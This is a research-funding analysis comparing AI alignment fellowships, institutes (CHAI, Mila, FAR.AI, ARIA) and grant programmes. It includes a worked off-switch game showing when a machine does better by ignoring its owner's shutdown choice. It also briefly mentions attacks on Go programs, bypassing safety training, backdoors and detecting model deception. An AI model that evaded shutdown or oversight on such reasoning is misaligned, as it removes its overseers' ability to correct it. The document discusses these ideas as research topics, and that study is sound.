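The records show that a doctoral fellow can be running a productive safety lab a few years later, as Jin does, and that students who are free to choose their topic can still work on alignment. They also show what kinds of people applied and won, which matters because a funder can change its selection rules more easily than it can change a researcher's interests.

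At most three of the seven fellows in the 2018 class had published safety papers by the end of 2020. Even if none of the three would have done so without the award, the programme had led only three people to publish safety papers by then, at a cost of about $415,000 each over the full five years. This upper limit on the programme's direct effect excludes later papers and any influence on other people, so it is a fair measure of the first two years but not of the whole investment.

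A high share of fellows working on alignment is much harder to interpret, because their records don't show how many would have done so without the award. In a hypothetical example, 60% of the 41 Open Phil fellows eventually work on alignment. If 50% of similar applicants without the award do too, the programme has added about four researchers, at more than $2 million each. If only 20% do, it has added about 16, at roughly $540,000 each.

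More than 1,100 people applied for the first four classes and 30 won, so there should be plenty of rejected finalists to compare with the fellows. The rejected finalists probably had slightly weaker records or less interest in AI's long-term effects, so the comparison would still somewhat overstate the fellowship's effect. Matching fellows with finalists whose topics were similar when they applied would reduce this bias.

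Even this comparison would detect only large effects. With 41 fellows and 41 finalists, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups would be about 20 percentage points. The comparison could distinguish 60% from 20%, but not 60% from 50%. Adding more finalists would help only a little, because there would still be just 41 fellows. Combining several programmes would give a larger sample, but AI2050 recruits professors and the Buterin fellowships recruit people already committed to safety, so an average across all three might not describe any of them well.

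## What grants to institutes and large labs produced

Four recipients of large grants for alignment research have used the money differently. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley leaned towards theory in its early years. Mila, a machine learning institute in Montreal, received money for professors and students to spend on safety projects of their choice. FAR.AI, a nonprofit lab, passes money on to academics for experiments. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) planned to fund many small theory teams and one large applied lab, but cancelled the lab before choosing who would run it. As with the fellowships, none of the four has a comparison group.

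| Recipient | Main funding | Term | Who chose the topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI | $5.6 million, then $12 million | Five years each | Stuart Russell and other professors |
| Mila | $2.4 million, then $2 million | Four years, then two | Professors and their students |
| FAR.AI's grants to researchers | $12 million | Not given | Researchers nominated by experts |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme | £59 million | Mid-2024 to the end of 2027 | A programme director, with teams proposing projects |

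### The Center for Human-Compatible AI

Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, founded CHAI in 2016 with a five-year grant of $5,555,550 from Open Philanthropy. According to the funder (Open Philanthropy, 2016), he would not have announced a new centre without substantial extra money, because most of the $2.1 million he had from other funders already had a use. Open Philanthropy hoped that a centre at a leading university would make AI safety a recognised part of computer science and draw more researchers into it. It estimated a 50% chance that within two years CHAI would be spending $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation.

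CHAI's research agenda came largely from Russell. *Progress Report* (Russell, 2020) proposes that a machine should try to give people what they want, start out unsure what that is, and treat their behaviour as evidence of it. Most AI systems instead pursue a fixed objective specified by their designers. CHAI researchers turned Russell's proposal into a mathematical model called an assistance game, in which a person and a machine share a goal but only the person knows what it is.

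The off-switch game, a result from 2017, shows why uncertainty might make a machine safer. Suppose a machine is considering an action that is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to its owner. Acting without asking is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the machine waits, an owner who knows the action's true value will allow it only when it is worth 10, so waiting is worth 5 on average. The machine therefore does best by leaving the owner able to switch it off.

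This depends on the owner's judgement. If the owner chooses wrongly more than 37.5% of the time, waiting is worth less than 2, and the machine does better by ignoring the owner. The argument also fails if the machine is certain about what the owner wants, because it then expects to gain nothing by waiting, even if its belief is wrong. Russell accepts this objection and regards the game as a partial solution. Research of this kind takes time and mathematical skill but very little compute.

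Russell highlights 20 technical papers from CHAI's first four years at Berkeley. Judging by his descriptions, seven are mainly theory, five are mainly empirical and eight combine the two. Andrew Critch proved in one of the theory papers that two AI systems with limited computing power can come to trust each other if each can inspect how the other works. In one of the empirical papers, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained AI players whose seemingly random behaviour made apparently reliable opponents fail.

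Open Philanthropy later provided more support for experiments at CHAI through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that hires staff and buys equipment for CHAI. Open Philanthropy reports that one grant, of $705,000 over two years, included a year's support for machine learning researchers, and that another, of $1,126,160, paid for a compute cluster and a part-time administrator. The cluster grant came after November 2019, and by then at least four of the five empirical papers were already online, so CHAI's researchers had begun doing experiments before they had their own cluster.

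In 2021 Open Philanthropy renewed its main grant to CHAI, which it now lists as $11,955,246 over five years. It also lists grants of $200,000 for students and postdocs and $500,000 for interns. The six grants total about $20 million, enough to fund roughly 93 more Open Phil AI Fellows. CHAI's goal changed little over this time. Russell (2023), in *Progress Report*, still describes it as redirecting AI research towards "provably beneficial systems".

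### Where CHAI's students went

CHAI's *Our People* lists 22 alumni, including 15 former doctoral students. Some entries are several years old, so a few people may have moved since.

| Destination | Number | Former doctoral students |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta | 5 | Michael Dennis, Smitha Milli, Rohin Shah, Sam Toyer, Olivia Watkins |
| AI safety nonprofits | 5 | Lawrence Chan, Daniel Filan, Vael Gates, Adam Gleave, Dan Hendrycks |
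| University faculty | 3 | Jaime Fernández Fisac, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Dorsa Sadigh |
| Other companies | 2 | Thomas Krendl Gilbert, Thanard Kurutach |

At least ten of the 15 went on to work at a safety nonprofit, on a company's safety team or in a university group that studies how AI systems can serve people's goals. This is a high proportion, but many were already interested in safety before they joined CHAI. Shah, for instance, was studying programming languages at Berkeley when he became convinced that safety was important, and he moved to CHAI in his fourth year.

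Gleave, Hendrycks and Milli also held Open Phil fellowships, so some of the same successes appear in both CHAI's record and the fellowship's, and they can't all be credited to either programme alone. Each kind of funding may also have made the other more effective, since fellows need supervisors and colleagues, and institutes benefit from students who bring their own money.

Russell counted papers by two CHAI alumni and judged that 33 of the 44 Sadigh had published since July 2016 related directly to the centre's goals, as did 12 of Fisac's 21. Both counts include papers from their time as students, and a centre reporting to donors has a reason to count generously. Still, these two professors seem to have kept more of their early interests than the British scientists on themed grants, who tended to return to their old topics. One likely reason is that Sadigh and Fisac learned the subject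 as students and had less earlier work to go back to.

### Mila and LawZero

In 2017, Mila received a grant of $2.4 million over four years for AI safety, about what Open Philanthropy spent on its ten doctoral fellows of 2020. According to Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms* (2017), $1.6 million went to Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues at the Université de Montréal. The other $800,000 went to Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup at McGill University.

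Mila already had plenty of money. Bengio said he could productively use $400,000 a year for safety research, and the funder gave him that amount. His lab was shorter of people ready to work on the subject than of money, which fits Myers and Tham's suggestion that large grants go into existing projects when suitable staff are scarce.

Bengio had suggested several projects, but the funder did not hold him to them. It particularly wanted his students to explore their own ideas and discuss them with other safety researchers. This gave the students much of the freedom of a fellowship, although their professors still controlled the money. The funder said it would probably not renew the grant if Bengio spent half or more of it on directions that it did not find promising. A student could therefore try an unusual idea, but a whole group that disagreed with the funder's advisers risked losing its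 support.

Open Philanthropy described the grant when it made it, so there is no account of the results. According to Open Philanthropy, it later gave Mila another $2 million over two years for safety research and CAN$295,900 for work on AI consciousness. The renewed support suggests that the funder was reasonably satisfied, but it doesn't show how much of the work was theory.

The best-known development came in 2025, when Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that aims to build "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts events without pursuing goals of its own. LawZero has since won an Alignment Project grant. The four-year grant from 2017 may have helped Bengio develop an interest in safety, but it ended long before LawZero began. He says he changed his priorities after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so the grant probably contributed little to that change.

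One of Bengio's students may have influenced him earlier. In *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, a forum discussion from the time, one commenter recalled that Bengio had been dismissive of AI safety three years before and thought a Future of Life Institute conference had changed his mind. Another credited David Krueger, a doctoral student who ran safety meetings at Mila. These are informal recollections, but they suggest that students can change what a professor studies. Krueger later became a professor, and in 2020 he and Critch wrote a long report on how 29 areas of AI research relate to existential risk.

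### FAR.AI as a lab and a funder

Gleave founded FAR.AI with others while finishing his doctorate at CHAI. The lab continued his work on attacks that make strong AI systems fail. For its best-known result, FAR.AI researchers and collaborators trained an adversary that regularly beat KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human player. This work needed engineers and a good deal of compute, but it grew out of a question Gleave had studied as a student before the lab existed.

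FAR.AI also gives money to researchers elsewhere. *Grantmaking* describes four projects at universities.

| Researcher | University | Project |
|---|---|---|
| Nicholas Tomlin | UC Berkeley | Explaining the decisions of superhuman AI in games such as chess and Go |
| Wenbo Guo | UC Santa Barbara | Automatic tests for attacks on language models |
| Ashwinee Panda | University of Maryland | Making safety training harder to undo or bypass |
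| Florian Tramèr | ETH Zurich | Robustness to poisoned data, model theft and hidden instructions |

All four are mainly empirical, and three concern attacks, which are Gleave's speciality. An institute that regrants money can spread its leaders' interests to other universities this way, but attacks on language models are a popular subject, and a different funder might well have picked similar projects. Four examples are too few to show what the whole $12 million paid for.

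FAR.AI has limited capacity to assess applications, so it accepts only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record. It plans to open public calls, but until then, academics whom these experts do not know have little chance of a grant. Dividing a large grant into small ones therefore does not guarantee variety, which also depends on who the nominators are.

### Safeguarded AI

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme originally aimed to give AI systems mathematical safety guarantees. For an AI system controlling an electricity grid, for example, a team would write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification of what counts as harm. The AI system would then have to prove that its plan kept the chance of harm below an agreed limit. A small, trusted program would check the proof, so nobody would need to trust the AI system. However, the guarantee would depend on the quality of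 the model and the specification. If the model left out a way for the grid to fail, a valid proof would not rule that failure out.

The programme began with theory, because existing mathematical languages each describe only some kinds of system. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals, offered up to £3.5 million in the first year for an expected 10 to 16 awards. ARIA eventually funded 22 projects, according to its *Safeguarded AI*. If it spent the full £3.5 million on them, they received an average of about £159,000 each, the size of a typical project grant. Universities host 16 of the projects. The other six belong to independent researchers, nonprofits and small companies, which would struggle to win most academic grants.

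Applicants had to explain how their problem differed from the research they would have done without ARIA. This is a sensible way to discourage relabelling of existing work, though applicants can exaggerate the difference. ARIA also considered putting early-career researchers in charge of projects and paying for over 80% of a senior academic's time. Teams could change direction if their problem turned out to be the wrong one, but they had to discuss the change with the programme director. ARIA surveyed the teams confidentially twice a year, partly to ask how well they worked with one another.

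In the next phase, ARIA planned to narrow the theory work to a single approach, with about £1.9 million and one lead author for a document defining the new languages. Aghion and colleagues recommend the same sequence from their model, giving researchers freedom early and controlling their work more as a project nears completion.

The applied parts of the programme were much larger. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025) set aside £14.2 million for software and user interfaces, with a decision after 12 months on whether each team should continue. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists £3.4 million for research on social and institutional questions. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the April 2025 call for a nonprofit lab, offered the largest single award, £18 million, to adapt leading AI models to write world models and search for proofs.

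| Part of the programme | Planned money | Planned number of teams |
|---|---|---|
| Theory, first year | Up to £3.5 million | 10 to 16 |
| Theory, second phase | £1.9 million | Not given |
| Software and interfaces | £14.2 million | 3 to 6 |
| Social and institutional questions | £3.4 million | 2 to 6 |
| Planning for the central lab | £1 million | Up to 5 |
| Central lab | £18 million | 1 |

The central lab would have received about 31% of the programme's £59 million, and the theory teams about 9%. ARIA wanted a single organisation partly because the lab's models could be dangerous if criminals or hostile governments obtained them. Applicants had to propose strong security and a way to decide which results to release, and ARIA warned that it might reject every application.

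### Why ARIA cancelled the central lab

The £18 million award was due to run from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027 (ARIA, 2025), but ARIA stopped the competition in late 2025. The programme director, David Dalrymple, said in an interview that AI companies' models had improved faster than he expected (ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025). He thought those models would soon have many of the abilities the lab was supposed to develop, even without the lab's work.

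Dalrymple told colleagues that he would probably choose no winner. The agency's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive. University committees rarely change course this fast, but by then up to five teams had spent three and a half months planning a lab that would never open.

ARIA itself lost little because it had committed no more than £1 million to planning, compared with £18 million for the lab. Funding the planning first gave it the option to stop that Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf describe, which was valuable because it gave ARIA time to learn how quickly AI was improving. If ARIA had made the award a year earlier, it might have paid for work that companies were about to do themselves.

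Dalrymple's forecast looks fairly good so far, judging by Claude's 3SUM result. But writing an accurate model of a power grid is a different task from proving a theorem about numbers, and companies may have little reason to work on such models. Since nobody ran the £18 million lab, it is impossible to know what it would have added.

The £18 million went to the programme's tools instead, according to *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann's revised plan from May 2026. These tools should let large numbers of AI agents write and check formal proofs while people review the assumptions. Ammann had by then replaced Dalrymple as programme director, and he stayed on as an adviser. ARIA also dropped a planned call for applications in areas such as energy and transport and turned to cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Existing application projects continued to their scheduled end.

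ARIA funds the new cybersecurity work through several large awards instead of one. The 2026 call offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each team building secure software and £2 million to £3 million to a team that would try to break it, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026). The call for software builders is now open on a rolling basis. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists the original machine learning area as cancelled.

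The theory teams fared better than the planned lab. In September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed at least 11 of the 22 projects as active and at least seven as closed, though a closed project may have reached the end of its term. Project leads Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers wrote a 2026 paper on how to combine proofs about the parts of a system into a proof that the whole is stable. The main test of the theory will be whether engineers can use it. Most of the projects are too recent to show where their junior researchers will go next.

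### Whether large grants lead to empirical work

Lab-scale grants do not have to lead to experiments, because they can pay for many theorists instead of compute. CHAI is a clear example. Its first grant averaged $1.1 million a year, enough for the stipends of about 14 postdocs at the Future of Life Institute's rate, none of whom would have needed a GPU.

ARIA chose the subjects of its programme first and set the budgets to match. It gave theory many small awards because theory is cheap, and planned one very large award for machine learning. The difference in size is no evidence that a larger award would have turned the same mathematicians into experimenters. The £18 million ended up funding software for formal proofs, which is neither theory nor an experiment on AI systems, so counting only those two types of work would miss most of the programme.

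FAR.AI's grants show that relatively small projects can be empirical too. FAR.AI's interests and its grantees' machine learning backgrounds explain this at least as well as grant size does.

When a lab starts may matter as much as who leads it. CHAI began in 2016, before researchers had large language models to test and when more of the field's work was theoretical. FAR.AI grew as those models developed. Within CHAI, all five of the mainly empirical papers that Russell highlights date from 2018 or later. If the same professors had received the same grant in 2022, they might have spent more of it on experiments. Four cases are too few to separate the effects of money, leadership and timing, but they suggest that a funder who wants theory or experiments should look first at who will run the lab and whom they plan to hire.

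### What an institute adds

An institute can create courses and seminars, which a fellowship that pays one student cannot do. CHAI's students had weekly seminars, new graduate courses and several professors to turn to. Fisac became interested in CHAI's work through a course that Russell taught in 2016. Six new doctoral students joined in autumn 2020, a record at the time, and Berkeley's admissions committee noticed more applicants mentioning CHAI.

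CHAI's annual workshop grew from 30 people in 2017 to 150 in 2020. Slightly over half of the 2020 participants reported that it had significantly changed their work. This is probably an overestimate, since the organisers invited people with a strong interest in the subject and relied on self-reports. Even so, the 2020 workshop had several times as many participants as the Open Phil AI Fellowship had students in five years.

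Employing engineers is another advantage of institutes, though they may struggle to keep them. Cody Wild, who helped write the paper on AI players that fail against strange opponents, was a research engineer at CHAI. CHAI (2021) announced that she was leaving for Google and that another engineer, Steven Wang, was starting a master's degree. Each had stayed about three years. A long grant gave CHAI more continuity in its professors and agenda than in its technical staff. The Danish centres of excellence probably had the same difficulty.

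The institute also came to depend heavily on one funder. By June 2022, CHAI had received over $17.1 million from Open Philanthropy and less than $1 million from two other donors, according to EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*. If Open Philanthropy had lost interest, the courses, engineers and workshops could all have suffered at once, whereas 90 fellows with five-year awards would at least have kept their stipends.

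### One director and many juniors

The main risk of an institute is that many junior researchers will work on one senior person's idea. At CHAI, 16 of the 20 highlighted papers concern assistance games or how machines can learn what people want. If that approach proves unsuitable for the most advanced AI systems, most of those papers will lose value together. Russell chose the papers to present his programme, so the list probably makes the centre look more uniform than it was. Filan, for example, studied how to understand what happens inside trained models, and Dennis worked on building training environments automatically.

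Other senior researchers also shaped the centre's work. Russell is an author of seven of the 20 papers, while Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor who studies how robots and people interact, is an author of at least 14. One or both of them worked on at least 16. Most of the experiments with human behaviour came from Dragan's side, and without her the centre would probably have been more theoretical. Critch brought different questions, along with his proof about cooperation between AI systems, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit. A funder worried about one director's influence can therefore reduce it considerably by backing several professors with different methods.

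Some of the agreement within an institute comes from selection. Students who like a director's ideas are more likely to apply, and the director is more likely to accept them. These students might have chosen similar topics even with a fellowship at another university. The same selection problem arises with the Howard Hughes investigators' labs.

A shared agenda may not last. Chan wrote a paper on assistance games as a student and later turned to interpretability and to evaluating language models. Hendrycks built an organisation around quite different questions from Russell's. CHAI seems to have helped these students enter the field more than it committed them to its theory in the long term. But they are among its best-known alumni, so they may not be typical.

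ARIA's programme director, Dalrymple, had a wider influence than any professor at CHAI. His vision shaped the work of 22 theory teams, and his change of mind ended an £18 million competition. But the teams were at separate institutions, and many had established research of their own to return to. A doctoral student whose only supervisor directs the institute is in a weaker position, because the same person may control the student's topic, salary and letters of recommendation.

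A fellowship held inside an institute can loosen the director's control over a student's research. The student still has access to the institute's seminars and engineers, and can turn down the director's project without losing a salary. Hendrycks, Gleave and Milli all had both a fellowship and this access for part of their time at Berkeley. Milli's fellowship topic was close to CHAI's main agenda, while Hendrycks's was further from it.

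## Theory and experiment in lists of funded projects

Funders' public grant lists cover many more research teams than the histories of a few institutes do. The Alignment Project's list is particularly useful because the project funded only alignment research and invited both mathematicians and experimenters to apply. Its awards are mostly project grants, so they help show whether theorists can win funding through written proposals.

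### The Alignment Project's first round

The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million. By the time it announced the first 60 awards, new partners had raised the total to £27 million, an average of £450,000 per award. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. The smallest is less than a year's stipend for a Future of Life Institute postdoc, and the largest is comparable to a small lab-scale grant.

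The institute also decides case by case what a team needs besides cash. This can include cloud computing, paid access to AI models and advice from alignment researchers. Private backers may invest in teams with a commercial idea. Two teams with the same cash award could therefore receive very different amounts of support, and an experimental team has more use for the computing.

The institute lists 16 backers, including itself. The other public bodies are the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, UK Research and Innovation, and ARIA. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research is also a backer. Four are companies: OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. The rest are foundations, funds and investors: Schmidt Sciences, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Halcyon Futures, the Safe AI Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy.

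More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The winning projects came from only eight countries, according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*. About 7.5% of applicants won. The institute rejected about 700 proposals at the first stage, based on submissions of at most 1,200 words, and 59% of the 101 it shortlisted won.

The institute had planned a second round for summer 2026, but the scheme is now closed, so there is no second list to compare with the first.

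### Which awards are theory?

The table below covers five awards with public descriptions and one paper that came out of the project. It classifies each as theory or empirical work by its main product, or as mixed if the description includes both or could fit either.

| Project | Main product | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism and information design (Bergemann and Morris) | Economic models of how AI systems respond to users and rules | Theory |
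| A Mathematical Model of Misalignment (Van Roy) | A general model of how training could produce a dangerously misaligned AI system | Theory |
| Precision optimisation and symmetry breaking (Silverstein and Ganguli) | A more predictable training method, tested at scale | Mixed |
| (Mis)aligned Preferences (Duchi, Johari and Van Roy) | An account of what data AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences | Mixed |
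| Scientist AI (LawZero) | An AI system designed to be safe | Empirical |
| *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* | Experiments on a method of training models | Empirical |

*MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, a notice from Stanford's department of management science and engineering, lists the two Van Roy projects. (Mis)aligned Preferences is hard to classify from its short description. The team could prove how much data is enough, or it could collect people's preferences and test what an AI system learns from them. John Duchi, who leads the project, is a statistician, so it could plausibly be theoretical. But a researcher's background doesn't always predict the method, since Ganguli is known for theory and his project includes large tests.

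Scientist AI is also a borderline case, because its main product is a working system. One part of the system proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The system also tracks where information from the web came from and how much to trust it. The table lists the project as empirical because LawZero can only find out by experiment whether this design works, but a definition of "empirical" limited to studies of existing models would exclude it.

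The six projects are not a representative sample of all 60, because the institute chose three of them to illustrate the range of its awards and Stanford publicised its own professors. Even if the six were a random sample, two theory projects out of six would be consistent with a true share of theory projects anywhere between about 4% and 78%.

The six show that theorists can win project grants. Economic models suggest that short project grants discourage untested theory, but a funder can still ask for it. The grants may still favour theory with a clear deliverable. Van Roy could promise a mathematical model of misalignment, whereas a theorist still looking for the right question would have had little to put in the budget and timeline.

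The call for proposals probably explains much of the theory on the list. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* arranges its questions by academic discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, and suggests readers go straight to their own field. The institute also wrote on LessWrong that it had deliberately chosen areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. Two of its advisers, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, particularly value methods with provable guarantees.

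By contrast, the Open Phil AI Fellowship gave its students much more freedom but recruited them from machine learning. Only five of its 41 students planned mainly theoretical work. Where a funder advertises may therefore affect the balance of theory and experiment more than whether it offers fellowships or project grants. A long fellowship advertised to mathematicians and economists might attract more theorists than either programme did.

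### Open Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving

In an earlier round, Open Philanthropy gave $15.7 million to alignment projects, which had to work with deep learning systems. This requirement made most pure theory ineligible. Open Philanthropy grouped the winners by research direction, including interpretability, measuring and forecasting risks, and better ways to train models with human feedback.

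Several of the winners also appear on other funders' lists. Ganguli won funding for interpretability and later shared the Alignment Project grant for a new training method. Ruth Fong, a 2018 Open Phil fellow, won a grant as a researcher at Princeton. Roger Grosse later became an AI2050 senior fellow. Because the same people have held different kinds of award, differences between the lists partly reflect what each funder asked them to do.

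Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical safety research was broader but still mostly experimental. It covered 21 research areas, including planted backdoors, ways to bypass a model's safeguards, and monitoring a model's internal activity for signs of bad behaviour. A few areas were open to theorists, such as why training tends to produce some solutions and not others. In its own call, the Alignment Project asks what an economist or a mathematician could contribute, while Open Philanthropy mainly describes experiments it would like someone to run.

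The difference matters because the Alignment Project was large compared with other spending on this research. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. Transformer, an AI news publication, gets most of its funding from Open Philanthropy. The Alignment Project's £27 million, or about $36 million, is three times as much, so a single call that favoured theory could noticeably change the mix of funded academic work. The estimate depends on what Transformer counted as alignment, and a count of all technical safety research would be higher.

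Under its new name, Coefficient Giving now spends far more on AI as a whole and makes larger grants. Its main AI fund lists 189 grants worth $324.3 million in 2025 and 75 worth $240.6 million so far in 2026, according to the grantmaking platform Manifund. The average grant rose from $1.7 million to $3.2 million. However, Coefficient Giving's public database omits a $160 million grant to the organisation Resolution, announced in July 2026. Including it would raise the 2026 average to $5.3 million.

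These totals do not show how much went to academics or to alignment. Lists of "AI safety" grants often include research on how criminals might misuse AI, which is a different problem from alignment. *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from the Frontier Model Forum, which AI companies set up, includes awards to the University of Illinois to test how well AI agents can hack and to Morgan State University to compare cybersecurity work with and without AI tools. A University of Toronto project on how AI agents might use sanctions to regulate one another is closer to alignment. All three appear to be empirical, but counting the first two as alignment research would exaggerate how much of the field is experimental.

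### Projects in short fellowships

In December 2026, Pranjal Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* analysed the public project lists of four short programmes: MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp. Garg, who had been applying for research assistant jobs in AI safety, wanted to find out which subjects senior researchers were training newcomers to study, and labelled each project or mentor's research area with one or more themes. Garg describes these projects as "more like a bet than a menu", because a mentor who offers one is committing time to it.

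A count of theoretical and experimental projects in short mentorship programmes is weak evidence of what people would study with a multi-year award. The mentor usually proposes the project, and the placement lasts only a few months, so a sensible mentor will offer something a newcomer can finish in that time. An experiment on an existing model is often suitable, while an attempt to find a new definition of misalignment might produce nothing before the programme ends. A five-year fellow has more time and more say over the topic.

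Project labels can also skew a count. SPAR, which matches newcomers with mentors, listed 137 projects for spring 2026. One, led by Dawn Song and Yiyou Sun at Berkeley, looks for signs of deception and power-seeking inside a model and tries to stop the model before it acts. SPAR files it under alignment, AI control (keeping AI systems safe even if they are misaligned) and mechanistic interpretability. Counting every label equally would count this project three times and a theory project with one label only once. The list also includes a project that is not alignment research, on how companies that make DNA to order should screen their customers' requests.

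Garg's data could be more useful for predicting who will apply for longer awards. Someone who spends three months on interpretability may well propose interpretability research for a doctorate. A researcher could test this by following the participants for a few years and comparing them with applicants the programmes narrowly rejected.

### How well experts can judge proposals

A funder choosing among proposals has to predict which research will be useful. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides the best available evidence on how consistently alignment researchers make such judgements. Its aim was to find out whether AI models could judge safety research, which first required finding out how far human experts agreed.

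The study began with 93 proposals presented in Anthropic's short fellowship programme. The team used Claude to work out a question that each proposal might answer, added some questions of their own, and had Claude write new proposals in response. Experienced safety researchers scored the new proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers considered each question, first alone and then in pairs, and could revise their scores after talking.

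Before discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better an estimated 53% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. After discussion, agreement among those who were strongly confident rose to 68%. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that human researchers agree on these pairs 77% of the time. This estimate compares scores from different people for each proposal. When they used only the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

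Agreement is not the same as accuracy. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and two experts independently identify it with probability a. They will agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)²

Agreement of 53% would then mean that each expert was right about 62% of the time, while agreement of 68% would mean about 80%, and agreement of 77% about 87%. But experts who have read the same papers may share mistaken beliefs, so they could agree often and still choose badly. Nobody has carried out the TASTE proposals to see which ones work.

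Panels can be more accurate than a single reviewer. If reviewers are independent and each is right 62% of the time, the majority will be right about 68% of the time with three reviewers and about 72% with five. The Alignment Project used expert reviewers and a moderation board for its full proposals, and its staff helped applicants to clarify their plans first. That should have reduced simple misreadings, but it couldn't help the roughly 700 applicants who had already been rejected.

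The 77% figure is also too high for the decisions funders find hardest, because it excludes close calls. When the institute cut its shortlist from 101 to 60, many proposals near the cutoff were probably of similar quality. Funders could choose among such proposals by lottery, which would lose little if experts can barely rank them, and would create the random comparison group that alignment funding has so far lacked.

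AI models are not yet a good substitute for human reviewers. The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs, give or take about 10 percentage points. It reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, so it seems to have matched only about four of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models give too much weight to how directly a proposal answers the question. That is a serious weakness for a funder with a narrow call, where most applicants answer the same question. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, though both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

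One reader of *TASTE* objected on LessWrong that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Real reviewers may have more time, and they know who the applicants are, whereas the proposals in the study had no research team behind them. The proposals were also all for empirical work. Theory may be harder to judge from a proposal, since the reviewer has to guess whether a definition that does not exist yet will be useful.

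If experts struggle to pick the best proposals, that is a reason to offer fellowships and other flexible awards, which let researchers drop a plan that turns out to be poor. Researchers with project grants may need the funder's permission to do the same. But fellowship panels have to predict who will do good research, and TASTE did not test how well they do that.

### What the lists leave out

A list of winners does not show whether a funder favoured theory or received a lot of theory proposals. Suppose 20 of the Alignment Project's 60 awards went to theory. If 160 of the 800 applications were for theory, then 12.5% of theory applications succeeded, compared with about 6% of the others, and the funder favoured theory. If 400 were for theory, the same 20 awards would mean that 5% of theory applications succeeded, compared with 10% of the others.

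Counting projects can also give a misleading idea of where the money went. In another invented example, 30 theory projects receive £200,000 each and 30 empirical projects receive £700,000 each. Theory has half the projects but only 22% of the £27 million total. The institute's announcement describes three projects but doesn't give the amount of money or computing each team received.

Titles and summaries can also mislead, because applicants write them to appeal to a funder and may be relabelling existing work. Classifying thousands of grants by hand is slow, so Manifund uses AI to assign most of the subject labels in Trace, its database of donations, and warns that the labels may be inaccurate. Trace also includes estimates for funders that do not report their grants. It is useful for finding grants, but anyone comparing theory with experiment should check the labels against the original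 descriptions.

Surveys of alignment research may be especially likely to miss early-stage theory. Arb Research, which reviewed the research agendas of 2025 with funding from Coefficient Giving, tried to include early-stage work but admits that it mostly captured problems already clear enough to write a paper about. A survey like this could easily overlook a theorist who spends two years trying to formulate a new problem, which may be the kind of work a fellowship is meant to allow.

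Lists also include little information about results, and it is not always clear from a paper which grant produced it. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) studies midtraining, a stage between a model's initial training and its final tuning that alignment researchers use to teach models how an AI system should behave. The paper acknowledges both the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving, and if both funders count it, the same result is counted twice. The researchers also used AI, under their supervision, to help develop ideas and run the experiments, so the size of the team and its grants do not fully indicate how much work went into the paper.

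Small grants sometimes lead to large ones. In August 2023, four people gave $143,000 through Manifund's regranting programme to start Timaeus, a nonprofit that uses mathematics to study how neural networks develop during training. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, the organisation that won the $160 million grant. A list of grants from 2023 would show only a small award for an unproven approach. Manifund tells this story in *Regranting in 2026*, an appeal for donations, and acknowledges that it is highlighting a few successes. To judge whether small grants are a good way to find such groups, a funder would also need to know what happened to other groups that started with similar sums.

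## Independence from companies and funders

An academic who studies alignment may need a company's models for an experiment, its money for a project, or its good opinion to get a job, and may also rely on a single foundation for the next grant. Independence therefore involves being free to choose the question, to publish the answer, and to refuse a job or further money from anyone with an interest in the result. An award can protect one of these freedoms and do little for the others. For example, a company might let a student study anything and publish everything, but the student may still avoid embarrassing it if next year's money depends on its goodwill.

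### The Buterin pledge

The Future of Life Institute uses the Buterin fellowships to discourage people from moving to AI companies. Before accepting one, a fellow must pledge to give half of their gross pay, including bonuses and stock options, to a charity agreed with the institute if they join certain companies within two years of finishing the fellowship. The pledge covers companies that are racing to build AI at or above human level and are not pushing for strong, binding regulation, and it names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It also applies to jobs on safety teams, because the institute considers these moves "a net negative for humanity".

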